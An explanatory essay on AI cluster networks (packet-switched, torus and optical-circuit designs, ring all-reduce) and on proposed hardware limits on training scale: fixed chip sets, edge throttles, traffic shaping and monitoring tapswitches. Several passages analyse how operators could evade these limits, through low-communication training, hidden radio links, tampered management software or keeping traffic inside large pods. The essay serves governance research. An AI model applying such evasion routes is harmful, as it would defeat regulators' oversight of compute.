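# AI clusters built without packet switches, and whether switch-based compute limits still hold

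## Packet switches, circuit switches and direct links

An AI cluster is a large group of chips that work together on one job, such as training a model. The chips exchange data constantly, so the network between them largely determines how big a job they can share. Most clusters send this data through packet switches, which read the address on each packet and forward it to the right port. Several proposals for governing AI would limit how many chips a developer can join in one training run by putting a cap, a throttle or a monitor in these switches.

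Some clusters send their fastest traffic without packet switches. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and links each one directly to its neighbours. Amazon did the same with its Trainium2 chip. Google also uses optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another without reading the data it carries. To work out whether a government could still enforce a switch-based rule in a cluster that has no switches, or has switches that cannot read data, it helps to know what the chips send each other and which devices handle it on the way.

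### Why training needs a network

A large model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up 400 gigabytes, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. Google's 2026 training chip, the TPU 8t, has 216 gigabytes of fast memory, as Gupta and Mugazambi report in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so the real shortfall is larger. Even a model that did fit would take far too long to train on a single chip.

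Engineers split the work among chips in three main ways. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an earlier Google supercomputer, describes all three. With data parallelism, each chip processes a different share of the training examples. With tensor parallelism, several chips divide a single large multiplication. With pipeline parallelism, each chip handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the chips that hold the adjacent layers. Developers often combine these methods.

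Data parallelism depends on an operation called all-reduce. After each training step, every chip has its own gradient, a list of proposed changes to the parameters computed from its own examples. Every copy of the model has to change in the same way, so each chip needs the sum of all the gradients. If four chips hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an all-reduce leaves each of them with 10.

Chips can do this while sending data only to their neighbours. Suppose they form a ring. Each chip sends a piece of its data to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. Once the sums are complete, they travel round the ring again so that every chip gets a copy. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* gives the time for the whole operation as about

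2V / W

where V is the size of the gradient in bytes and W is the bandwidth of a link, counting both directions. The number of chips does not appear. A longer ring needs more steps, but each step moves a smaller piece. Summing one gigabyte over links of 200 gigabytes a second takes about 10 milliseconds, whether the ring has 8 chips or 16. The formula breaks down for very small arrays, because each step has a fixed delay of about a microsecond and a longer ring then does take longer.

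In an all-to-all operation, every chip sends different data to every other chip. Mixture-of-experts models need this because their many sub-networks, called experts, are spread over many chips, and each fragment of text goes to only a few experts. On a single ring, an all-to-all takes V / 4W, an eighth of the time of an all-reduce on an array of the same size. But V is now the total data on all the chips, so it grows with the cluster. On a grid with a fixed amount of data per chip, by the textbook's formula, the time is proportional to the grid's longest side. Most of the data has to pass through other chips to reach its destination, and it passes through more of them on a longer grid.

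### The scale-up and the scale-out network

Large clusters have at least two networks for this traffic. The scale-up network is the fastest and lets a group of chips work almost as one machine. The scale-out network is slower and connects many of these groups across a data centre.

In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs (Nvidia's AI chips) forms one scale-up network. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU inside the rack, counting both directions, and 1.6 terabits a second for the scale-out connection. That is 1.8 terabytes a second each way inside the rack and 0.2 outside it. Nvidia uses packet switches for both networks.

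Google uses packet switches between its scale-up groups but not inside them. Each group, which Google calls a pod or superpod, can hold 9,600 TPU 8t chips. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes Virgo, the scale-out network that joins pods to each other. Virgo can link 134,000 of the same chips through two layers of packet switches. A rule defined in terms of packet switches would therefore still cover traffic between Google's pods, but not traffic inside them.

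Developers try to keep the heaviest communication inside the pod, where the network is faster. *Distributed Computing in Pallas for TPUs*, part of the manual for Google's machine-learning software JAX, recommends using the slower network between pods for less demanding work such as data parallelism.

### What each device reads, and what it can block

A packet switch reads the address at the front of each packet, looks up which port leads there, and sends the packet on. If the port is busy, the switch briefly holds the packet in memory. Because it handles each packet separately, it can also drop, delay or count the packets that go from one particular chip to another. This processing adds a delay, which *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts at several tens of nanoseconds per switch, and sometimes hundreds.

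Unlike a packet switch, an optical circuit switch passes light from one fibre to another without decoding the signal. It therefore works the same way at any data rate and with any format, and cannot detect where one packet ends and the next begins. The kind Google builds steers the light with arrays of tiny tilting mirrors. Each incoming fibre joins exactly one outgoing fibre, along a path engineers call a cross-connect, and stays joined to it until software moves the mirrors. In *The Biggest Difference Between GPUs vs TPUs*, mlkan reasonably complains that the word "switch" is overloaded, since it covers both this device and the packet switch.

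Moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, and one millisecond is ten thousand times as long as a 100-nanosecond delay in a packet switch. An optical circuit switch of this kind could not choose a new path for every packet, even if it could read the addresses. It also cannot store packets while the mirrors move because, as *The Power of Indirection* (2026) points out, no optical equivalent of a memory buffer is available, so the chips have to stop sending on a fibre before its path changes. An optical circuit switch can therefore block traffic only by leaving a fibre unconnected, which cuts off everything on that fibre at once.

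A direct link is a cable or fibre that joins two AI chips with no packet switch between them. A plain cable does not read or block the data it carries, and the connection changes only when somebody unplugs it.

### The same 64 chips, wired three ways

A hop is one link on a message's route, from one device that forwards packets to the next. The network diameter is the number of hops on the shortest route between the two chips that are furthest apart. Eight chips in a line have a diameter of 7. If a cable joins the two ends to make a ring, the diameter falls to 4, because a message can go either way round.

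Bisection bandwidth measures how much data can cross the middle of a network. It is the total capacity of the links cut when the chips are split into two equal halves in the way that cuts the least capacity. If each link carries 100 gigabytes a second, the line of eight chips has a bisection bandwidth of 100 gigabytes a second because the cut goes through one link, and the ring has 200 because it goes through two. All-to-all traffic depends heavily on this number, since about half of the data has to cross the middle.

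Now take 64 chips with six equal links each.

The packet-switched version adds six switches with 64 ports each, and one cable runs from every chip to every switch. A message from any chip to any other crosses one switch and no other chip. That makes two hops, although some writers count it as one. Any half of the chips can send to the other half at full speed, over 32 × 6 = 192 links. Amazon sells a switched system of this size, the first version of its Trainium3 UltraServer, described in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*. Nvidia's racks follow the same principle, with 18 switch chips connecting all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*. In larger clusters the switches form layers, and a message may cross three switches, going up from a lower one to an upper one and down to another lower one. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect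 Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) calls one such layered design, the fat-tree, the de facto standard for AI clusters.

The fixed torus arranges the chips in a 4×4×4 grid without switches and links each chip directly to its nearest neighbours in all three dimensions. With only those links the grid is a mesh, and a message between opposite corners needs 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 hops. Further cables join each face of the grid to the opposite face, which turns every row into a ring and the mesh into a torus. This doubles the number of links across the middle from 16 to 32 and reduces the diameter, the number of hops between the chips farthest apart, to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A message between those chips passes through five others.

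Amazon's previous UltraServer, with 64 Trainium2 chips, has this shape. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* shows four servers, each a 4×4 torus, with rings that connect the matching chips in each server. Its links are less even than those in the example, because each chip has 1,024 gigabytes a second of bandwidth within its server and 256 to the other three servers.

The optical version divides the torus into eight blocks of 2×2×2 chips. The 12 cables inside each block stay fixed, while the 24 links that leave its faces become fibres running to a set of 12 optical circuit switches. If software sets the cross-connects to form a 4×4×4 torus, the hop counts are the same as before. A message between the furthest chips still passes through five other chips. It also crosses three optical circuit switches, which add no hops because they forward no packets.

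| | Packet switches | Fixed torus | Blocks and optical circuit switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 384 cables | 192 cables | 96 cables, 96 optical paths |
| Diameter | 2 hops | 6 hops | 6 hops |
| Devices between the furthest chips | 1 packet switch | 5 other chips | 5 other chips, 3 optical circuit switches |
| Links across the middle | 192 | 32 | 32 |
| To change the wiring | Not needed: any chip reaches any other | Move cables | Move mirrors, in milliseconds |

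The optical version also allows the blocks to be rearranged. The same eight blocks could form a longer 2×4×8 torus, with a diameter of 7, or two separate groups of 32 chips with no path between them.

Google's real blocks are bigger. Jouppi and colleagues describe a TPU v4 block as a 4×4×4 mesh of 64 chips in one rack. Copper cables connect the chips within the block, and 96 fibres connect the block to 48 optical circuit switches. For a job that uses a single block, the optical switches only close the rings. For larger jobs, they connect as many as 64 blocks, or 4,096 chips.

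The table also shows why designers disagree about which network is best. The torus needs no switches and half as many cables as the switched version, and it handles all-reduce well. But it has a sixth as many links across the middle, and its diameter grows as chips are added. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate a diameter of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops for a torus of 8×8×16 chips. Amazon replaced the torus with switches in Trainium3, and AWS gives all-to-all traffic as a main reason.

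### What "switchless" means

Engineers sometimes call a torus "switchless", meaning that the network has no separate packet switches. The AI chips themselves read the address on each packet, so that messages can travel beyond neighbouring chips. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) explain in *Resiliency at Scale* that every TPU v4 chip contains a small switch, with a table that lists where to send a packet for each destination chip. A packet therefore goes through a switch at every chip it passes through. Google's own software fills in the tables when a job starts, and no outside network equipment takes part.

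## How a compute limit in the network would work

A chip that cannot exchange gradients quickly contributes little to a large training run, so several researchers have proposed rules that would limit how many chips can communicate with each other at full speed. Traffic between these capped groups would be slow or impossible. Developers could still run finished models for users (inference), because this needs far less communication between groups.

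Some proposals build the limit into the AI chip, where it would work regardless of how the network is built. Others put it in network equipment, such as a packet switch or a throttle at the edge of the group, where it would work only if the traffic passes through that equipment.

### Limits built into the chip

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an early proposal for such a limit followed a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The proposal would keep communication between AI chips below 1 gigabyte a second, except within a pre-authorised group.

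*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors at RAND, a US research institute, describes a similar mechanism called the "fixed set". According to its subtitle, as shown on the copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper aims to find technical solutions that would exempt some chips from US export controls. The idea is that a chip that cannot join a large cluster may be safe to sell more widely. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes letting exporters ship extra chips to less trusted countries if those chips have a new security certification backed by hardware mechanisms.

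*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a fixed set would work. The supplier assembles chips into a group, and each chip is authorised to communicate at high speed only with the other members. Its connection to anything outside the group is very slow. A hardware root of trust, a secure circuit used to verify the rest of the system, protects these settings. The chips also test themselves and stop working if they find altered firmware or an extra chip in the group.

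Chips in large clusters fail regularly, which is a problem for a group with fixed membership. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken chips securely as an open question.

They also describe an adjustable cap that doesn't restrict chips to a fixed group. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identity before they exchange data. Each chip also limits how many other chips it communicates with. A regulator might set this cap at a few hundred for most customers and at many thousands for a licensed developer. The chips check the cap from time to time, and if the regulator has lowered it, they slow down or cut off their communication.

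O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether AI chips or network equipment should enforce the cap. In one option they discuss, every chip encrypts all the data it sends to other chips, and whoever hands out the decryption keys decides how many chips can work together. Nvidia's H100 chip already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but it would probably need more of them for NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs.

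### A throttle at the edge of the group

Designing new chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) keeps the idea of the fixed set but puts the limit in the network rather than the chip, so that operators could add it to existing data centres.

In this design, a special piece of network equipment sits between each capped group and the rest of the data centre. A mechanical control on the equipment selects one of two speeds, for example 400 gigabits a second or 1 megabit a second. At the high speed the group can take part in a large training run. At the low speed it can do little except inference. The setting is visible to inspectors and on security cameras, so a foreign government could check compliance without looking at the operator's code, data or models. However, the government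 would need regular physical access to the building.

Operators could also remove such equipment fairly easily. Scher and Thiergart see this as both a strength and a weakness, because governments may be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave, but a change of policy could end the limit quickly.

To find a suitable speed, they work through the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on H100s. For most of that training, each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so they take 128 as the size of the capped group. They then compare the data such a group has to send and receive during training and during inference.

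During training, the groups exchange gradients after every step. There is one gradient for each parameter, at two bytes each:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

They estimate that a step took about 6.2 seconds. If a central server adds up the gradients, each group has to send 810 gigabytes and receive 810 gigabytes in that time, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

During inference, a group receives and sends only tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. In Meta's tests, 16 chips read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts a second. At the same rate, 128 chips would read 40,000:

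40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes a second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference (131 gigabytes a second compared with 85 kilobytes). Gradients account for nearly all of the difference, since the text a group reads during training would need only about 45 kilobytes a second.

A regulator could not just put the cap in the middle of this gap, because developers can train with less communication if they have to. Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could send 100 times less data in each exchange and make exchanges 100 times less often. The run would then need to send only about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which leaves room for the 85 kilobytes of inference traffic but would still make the determined developer's run about 100 times slower.

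A rule's effect also depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to a group of chips. If the 1 gigabyte a second in the earlier export-control proposal applied to each chip, 128 chips would together have 128 gigabytes a second, almost exactly what Llama's ordinary training needed.

With a cap as low as 1 megabit a second, loading Llama into a group would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators use the high speed for brief periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could try to exchange gradients during these periods too, but at 6.2 seconds a step, a group would complete almost 28,000 training steps between one period and the next. In the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite, the longest interval between exchanges was 500 steps.

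Developers could also use pipeline parallelism between the groups, sending only each token's intermediate results from one group to the next. This needs much less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model with 5,000 intermediate numbers per token, at 16 bits each. Under their cap, 12.5 tokens a second could pass between groups. Even if the developer compressed the results a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's did.

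They rate the design as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop. The hardest part may be closing off other routes for data. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone would carry 500 times as much data as the cap allows, so they suggest enclosing each group in metal to block radio signals. They are also unsure how to treat models that produce images or video, whose outputs are much bigger than text. The limit could also weaken if training methods changed and developers used most of their computing power to have models generate practice data, because that work would count as inference and the cap would not slow it.

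### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's more recent *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* takes the same basic approach. It proposes dividing a data centre into capped groups, each just large enough to run the biggest model that the rules allow. A traffic shaper on each group's connection to the outside would hold traffic below a set rate, and a special router would send each user request to a randomly chosen group. Cameras, inspections and enclosures would protect all this equipment.

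Lucid's example of a group is one Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, running a model of 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Lucid proposes a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. It based the cap on an estimate of the heaviest traffic that legitimate use could produce. At full capacity, the rack could read about 450,000 tokens a second, which is 1.8 megabytes of plain text. The formatting and encryption around each request raise this to 5 or 6 megabytes, and requests full of images could raise it to between 30 and 60 megabytes, at most about half the cap.

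Per chip, this is almost 1,800 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's cap. Lucid can allow so much because it aims only to stop developers from training a new model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of today's biggest. Training takes more memory than inference, and at 8 bytes per parameter such a model would need 480 terabytes. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, even counting the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. One copy would therefore fill 16 racks, and intermediate results would have to cross the capped connections for every token.

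Lucid estimates the slowdown with a formula, which in simplified notation is

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × B / (f × C)

- T is the number of tokens a second that each rack could train on without a cap, about 12,000.
- S is the number of racks that hold one copy of the model, here 16. Each token's results pass through all of them and back again, which makes 2 × 15 = 30 crossings.
- B is the data sent at each crossing, about 8,000 bytes if the developer compresses it fourfold.
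- C is the cap, 125 million bytes a second.
- f is the share of racks that hold the part of the model a message is meant for, here 1/16. The router picks racks at random, so on average only one message in 16 arrives where it is useful.

With these numbers the slowdown is

12,000 × 30 × 8,000 / (125,000,000 / 16) ≈ 370

Lucid rounds this down to "at least 350". It presents the figure as a minimum and makes most uncertain assumptions in the developer's favour, including that no chip ever fails or waits for another. Without the fourfold compression, the slowdown is about 1,500. At a slowdown of 370, a training run that would normally occupy 440 racks for three months would take 10,000 racks about four years.

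Lucid's minimum depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If the operator could choose which racks share a router, the minimum would fall by a factor of 16, to about 25, so the company wants auditors to assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly. Stronger compression and a model with unusually small intermediate results would together lower the minimum to about 140, though nobody has demonstrated either advance at this scale. The slowdown also shrinks in proportion if the regulator chooses a higher cap, and it is smaller for a new model only twice as large as the current ones. Lucid produced the analysis with an AI research tool.

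The design would also change how developers run their models, because the racks could only answer requests. Any web search or program a model used would have to run on a computer outside the rack, which would send the result back as a new request.

### Low-communication training

A common objection to bandwidth caps is that developers are learning to train with less bandwidth. One method, DiLoCo, gives each group of chips its own copy of the model. The groups train separately for many steps and then combine their changes. Scher and Thiergart report that a model of 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model of 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse even with 125 steps. Developers can also compress what they send. One technique shrank gradients by a factor of 117 without harming the results, although its inventors tested it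 on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which is easier than training from scratch.

Those results are small in scale. Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Llama 3.1 405B is about 40 times as large. Still, the trend worries people who otherwise favour limits on compute. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), caps on chip networking may bring modest benefits in the near term, but their long-term value is increasingly doubtful.

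Scher and Thiergart answer that better methods are unlikely to fully close the gap between gradients and tokens, although regulators may have to lower the cap over time. Lucid answers that DiLoCo requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model, and a model of 60 trillion parameters does not fit in one rack's memory.

This second answer offers little protection against smaller models. Llama 3.1 405B would fit easily in one of Lucid's racks. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, training it with low-communication methods takes 13 megabytes a second for each group of 128 H100s. Lucid's rack has newer chips and would process the text five to six times as fast, so it would need about 73 megabytes a second, which is below the cap of 125. Lucid says it does not try to stop training within a single rack, but it expects the cap and the router to prevent such runs from spreading efficiently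 over many racks. If Scher and Thiergart's assumptions are right, the cap would not prevent that spread for a model of Llama's size.

A cap close to what inference needs is therefore much more robust than one with generous headroom, but it is also harder on legitimate users, especially those who work with images and video.

### What a packet switch can see

A government might prefer to monitor traffic between chips rather than slow it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a "tapswitch", a packet switch whose chip copies a sample of the passing data to a monitoring port. The sample would include gradients and other intermediate results. These are distinctive enough to identify a particular computation, so an inspector could compare them with what the operator claims to be running.

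Doing this inside the switch makes sense because racks contain a lot of copper cable. An inspector can monitor an optical fibre by splitting off a little of the light and letting the rest continue, but a device monitoring copper has to decode the fast electrical signal and send it on again, which is difficult and adds delay. A switch chip already decodes the signal, so copying the data there would add no delay and take up very little space on the chip.

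However, only the company that designs the switch chip can add this function, and in Nvidia's racks that is Nvidia. Cankaya expects any method of monitoring copper links to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

A single switch also has little information about the rest of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A switch with 64 ports can identify the 64 devices connected to it, but not everything beyond them. In a large cluster with several layers of switches, some switches connect only to other switches. To count the chips in a training run, a regulator would have to combine reports from all the switches and be sure that none was missing. Operators already have management software that provides an overview of the whole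 cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it, since the operator might find cheap ways to tamper with it.

A throttle at the edge of a group avoids the counting problem because it can limit the data that leaves the group, whatever is on the other side. But somebody then has to make sure that the data has no other way out. This is especially important for gradients, because once a group has added up its own, a few devices can carry the total for all of its chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore warn that an operator might need to compromise only a few devices, whereas some other mechanisms would require tampering with every chip.

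The proposals differ in how far they depend on network equipment:

| Proposal | Where it acts | Chips in the group | Speed between groups | Depends on network equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set (Kulp and co-authors) | AI chip | Fixed in advance | Very low | No |
| Adjustable cap (O'Gara and colleagues) | AI chip or network equipment | Set by a regulator | Low or none | Only in the network version |
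| Throttle (Scher and Thiergart) | Edge of the group | 128 | 1 megabit a second | Yes |
| Traffic shaping (Lucid Computing) | Edge of the rack | 72 | 1 gigabit a second | Yes |
| Tapswitch (Cankaya) | Packet switch | No limit | No limit, monitoring only | Yes |

### Designs without a pilot

All of these are designs, and there is no sign that anyone has piloted one in a working data centre. Lucid says its design has not been implemented or tested against people trying to defeat it. It says its engineers are building a proof of concept to test at a partner's cluster. Cankaya lists pilots among the work still to do.

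The fixed set's restriction on outside bandwidth does not yet exist, according to Ansari, who graded 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. H100s already have the fast connections that a group would use internally, but nothing in them enforces a slow connection to chips outside the group. Ansari rates restrictions inside the chip as speculative, the lowest of four grades. Ansari gives limits in external equipment the second-highest grade, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

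*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) still described hardware enforcement as largely a matter of policy proposals. They designed a throttle that slows the memory system inside a GPU and does not change the network. It cut the chip's speed by up to 80% in simulations, but they did not build it.

Governments have used network speed in rules before, though not to throttle a running cluster. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters above a certain computing power if their networks also ran faster than 100 gigabits a second. The 2022 US export controls used the speed of a chip's connections as a main criterion for deciding which chips companies could sell to China. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the rule relied too heavily on this criterion.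 Manufacturers could understate a chip's connection speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. A regularly inspected throttle would be harder to evade than a rule based on the speed listed on a data sheet, but the export controls still give reason to doubt any limit that depends on the manufacturer's or the operator's word.

### Four premises

A switch-based limit can hold down the size of a training run only if four things are true.

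The limit works only if fast traffic between chips crosses governed equipment, because a throttle or monitor has no effect on data that never reaches it. This is why Scher and Thiergart want cameras, inspections and metal enclosures around each group, and why Lucid would open the servers to look for undeclared network cards. In an Nvidia rack, messages between GPUs pass through switch chips, where a regulator could at least in principle monitor them, but direct links between chips have no switch at which to do this.

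*The equipment can measure the traffic or block it.* Proposals differ in how much information about the traffic the equipment needs. Lucid's traffic shaper only has to count bytes, which works even if the data is encrypted. A tapswitch has to copy the data itself. A cap on the number of chips requires equipment that can identify which chips are communicating, and an optical circuit switch cannot do that from the light it carries.

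*Operators cannot get ungoverned substitutes.* Scher and Thiergart propose that regulators monitor the supply chain for network equipment, so that nobody could quietly install a faster version. The rule would also fail if an operator could buy or design a cluster that works without the governed equipment. Scher and Thiergart admit that over many years, a determined country might build its own unregulated AI chips.

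*The capped group is too small for a large training run.* Each step of Llama's training covered about 16 million tokens, and a group of 128 chips handled about 131,000 of them. One group alone would have needed about 120 times as long, or 30 years instead of three months. A single rack would need 110 years for the run in Lucid's example.

A fixed set enforced inside the AI chip does not require governed network equipment, because the chip itself blocks communication with chips outside the set. For the limit to work, the set must be small and developers must be unable to buy chips without the restriction.

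The size of the group is the easiest of these conditions to overlook, because it depends on what the regulator counts as one group. A rule might count each scale-up network as one group and act only on the traffic between them. That would be a tight limit if each network were a rack of 72 GPUs. But Cankaya notes that Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and that a frontier training run could finish inside one pod without its data reaching a monitor between pods.

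## Torus and mesh networks, where the chips forward the traffic

Google's pods can do without separate packet switches because every TPU has an on-chip router, a small switch that forwards packets for other chips. Google has built its training chips this way since the TPU v2 of about 2017. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) reports that the v2's router had four links and that a program could reach another chip by giving its number. The idea is older than AI clusters. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) compares Google's network to that of the Cray T3D, a supercomputer of about 1993 whose processors formed a 3D torus.

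### One packet's journey

Zu and colleagues describe the TPU v4 network in enough detail to follow a single packet. For example, a job might use 512 chips in an 8×8×8 torus, where each chip's position has three coordinates from 0 to 7, and the chip at (1, 0, 0) might need to send data to the chip at (5, 0, 6).

A transfer starts with an instruction in the compiled program to copy data from one chip's memory to another's. The sending chip reads the data from its memory and feeds it to its router without involving the server's CPU. The router looks up the destination chip's number in its forwarding table to find the outgoing link, then sends the packet.

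Google fills in the tables so that a packet finishes travelling in one dimension before starting the next, and takes the shorter way round each ring. In this example the packet moves along x first. Positions 1 and 5 are opposite each other on a ring of eight, so both directions take four hops. When the directions tie, packets starting from an even position go up and those starting from an odd position go down, which balances the load. This packet starts from 1, so it goes down through (0, 0, 0), (7, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0). It doesn't need to move along y. Along z the shorter way from 0 to 6 is also down, so it passes through (5, 0, 7) and arrives at (5, 0, 6) after six hops in total.

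Five other TPUs forwarded the packet. Google builds these networks from 4×4×4 blocks of chips, so two of the six hops (from 0 to 7 along x, and again along z) crossed between blocks through an optical circuit switch. The other four hops used copper links.

Fixed routes also keep the router simple. Packets in a ring can block each other forever if each one is waiting for buffer space that the next one occupies. TPU packets always travel along the dimensions in the same order, so the router needs only two virtual channels, which are separate queues that share a link, to prevent this.

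### Four layers of protocol

Google divides the work of moving data between chips into four layers, and different software controls each one.

| Layer | What it does | Software in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Copies data from one chip's memory to another's | XLA |
| Routing | Picks the outgoing link at each chip | libtpunet |
| Data | Gets packets across one link, complete and in order | libtpunet, healthd |
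| Physical | Turns a cable or fibre into a working link | Pod Manager, chip manager, healthd |

At the physical layer, a program called the Pod Manager, which runs on separate control servers, sets up the optical paths between blocks. A manager on each chip then gets the links working, and a program called healthd on every server monitors their quality.

The data layer hides link errors by resending lost data. It also stops a chip from sending more than its neighbour can store. The receiver grants credits for its free buffer space, and the sender waits when it has no credits left.

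At the routing layer, a software library called libtpunet fills in the forwarding tables. It finds out which neighbours each chip has, works outwards until it has a map of the whole job, and checks the map against the shape the user asked for. Then it numbers the chips and computes the tables, which stay the same until the job ends. The compiler, XLA, works only at the top layer, where it turns the user's program into copy instructions that the lower layers and the hardware carry out.

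In a switched cluster, the forwarding tables sit in separate equipment that somebody other than the user can own and inspect. On a TPU, the table is inside the accelerator, and the library that writes it, libtpunet, runs as part of the user's job. But libtpunet has a complete list of the chips in the job, which no single packet switch does. A regulator who wanted to use that list, or to put a cap in the router, would need the cooperation of the company that designs the chip.

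### Links and distances

In a torus every chip has two neighbours in each dimension, so a chip in a 2D torus has four links and a chip in a 3D torus has six. Each link joins two chips, which means that a 3D torus has three links for every chip. Krause (2026), in *Shiftfly*, gives the general formula for the diameter. For a torus with sides k₁, k₂ and k₃ it is

⌊k₁/2⌋ + ⌊k₂/2⌋ + ⌊k₃/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A packet never has to go more than halfway round any ring.

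| System | Chips | Shape | Links per chip | Total links | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 | 16×16 | 4 | 512 | 16 |
| TPU v3 | 1,024 | 32×32 | 4 | 2,048 | 32 |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 16×16×16 | 6 | 12,288 | 24 |
| TPU v5e and v6e | 256 | 16×16 | 4 | 512 | 16 |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 3D torus | 6 | 28,800 | about 33 |
| Trainium2 | 64 | 4×4×4 | 6 | 192 | 6 |

Krause inferred the figure for the TPU 8t from its number of chips.

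A third dimension makes routes much shorter. TPU v4 has four times as many chips as TPU v3 but a smaller diameter, while a 2D torus with the same 4,096 chips would have a diameter of 64. Distances still grow as chips are added, but doubling the diameter of a 3D torus allows eight times as many chips. Routes in a pod several times larger than today's would therefore be noticeably longer, but not impossibly long.

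### Why all-reduce suits a ring

The first half of a ring all-reduce, called reduce-scatter, leaves each chip with the finished total for one piece of the data. The second half, called all-gather, gives every chip the other finished pieces.

Suppose four chips each have a 4-gigabyte gradient and split it into four 1-gigabyte pieces. For one parameter in the first piece, the chips hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.

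1. Chip 1 sends its piece to chip 2, which adds its own value and gets 3.
2. Chip 2 sends the result to chip 3, which gets 6.
3. Chip 3 sends the result to chip 4, which gets 10, the final total.
4. Over three more steps, the 10 travels on to chips 1, 2 and 3.

The other three pieces make the same trip at the same time, each starting from a different chip. So every chip sends 1 gigabyte in each of the six steps, or 6 gigabytes in all.

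With n chips and a gradient of size V, there are 2(n − 1) steps, and each chip sends V/n in every step. The total that each chip sends is

2(n − 1)/n × V

For four chips this is 1.5 times the gradient, for 16 chips 1.875 times, and for 256 chips 1.992 times. It stays below 2V however long the ring is. If one chip in a group of 256 collected all the gradients, it would receive 255 times the size of the gradient. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) describes the ring as the method that makes the best use of bandwidth, and notes that Nvidia's communication software also uses it for large gradients, even though Nvidia's GPUs have switches.

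In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends data only to the next chip in the ring. A torus links those chips directly, so no two messages compete for the same link and no chip has to forward anything. The network's diameter therefore makes no difference, and a rule limiting how far packets could travel through on-chip routers would do nothing to stop this kind of all-reduce.

A single ring through 256 chips would need 255 steps for each half of the all-reduce, and the small delay at every step would add up. Engineers avoid this by working along one dimension at a time. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020) describes a large TPU v3 machine that summed gradients this way. On a 16×16 torus, the first reduce-scatter takes 15 steps and leaves each chip with a sixteenth of the data. The second takes another 15 steps but handles only that sixteenth. Each chip sends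 15/16 of V and then 15/256 of V, for a total of 255/256 of V. This is the same amount as in a single ring, but it takes 30 steps instead of 255.

Google's results are consistent with this. Norrie and colleagues measured six of the company's production programs on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Three ran at 99% of perfect scaling, which means almost 1,024 times as fast as on one chip, and a fourth ran at 96%. The other two reached 40% and 14%. They depended on embeddings, which are large lookup tables spread over many chips, and these produce all-to-all traffic. Jouppi and Swing (2023) report nearly linear speedups on up to 3,072 TPU v4 chips, again except for recommendation models, which use embeddings heavily.

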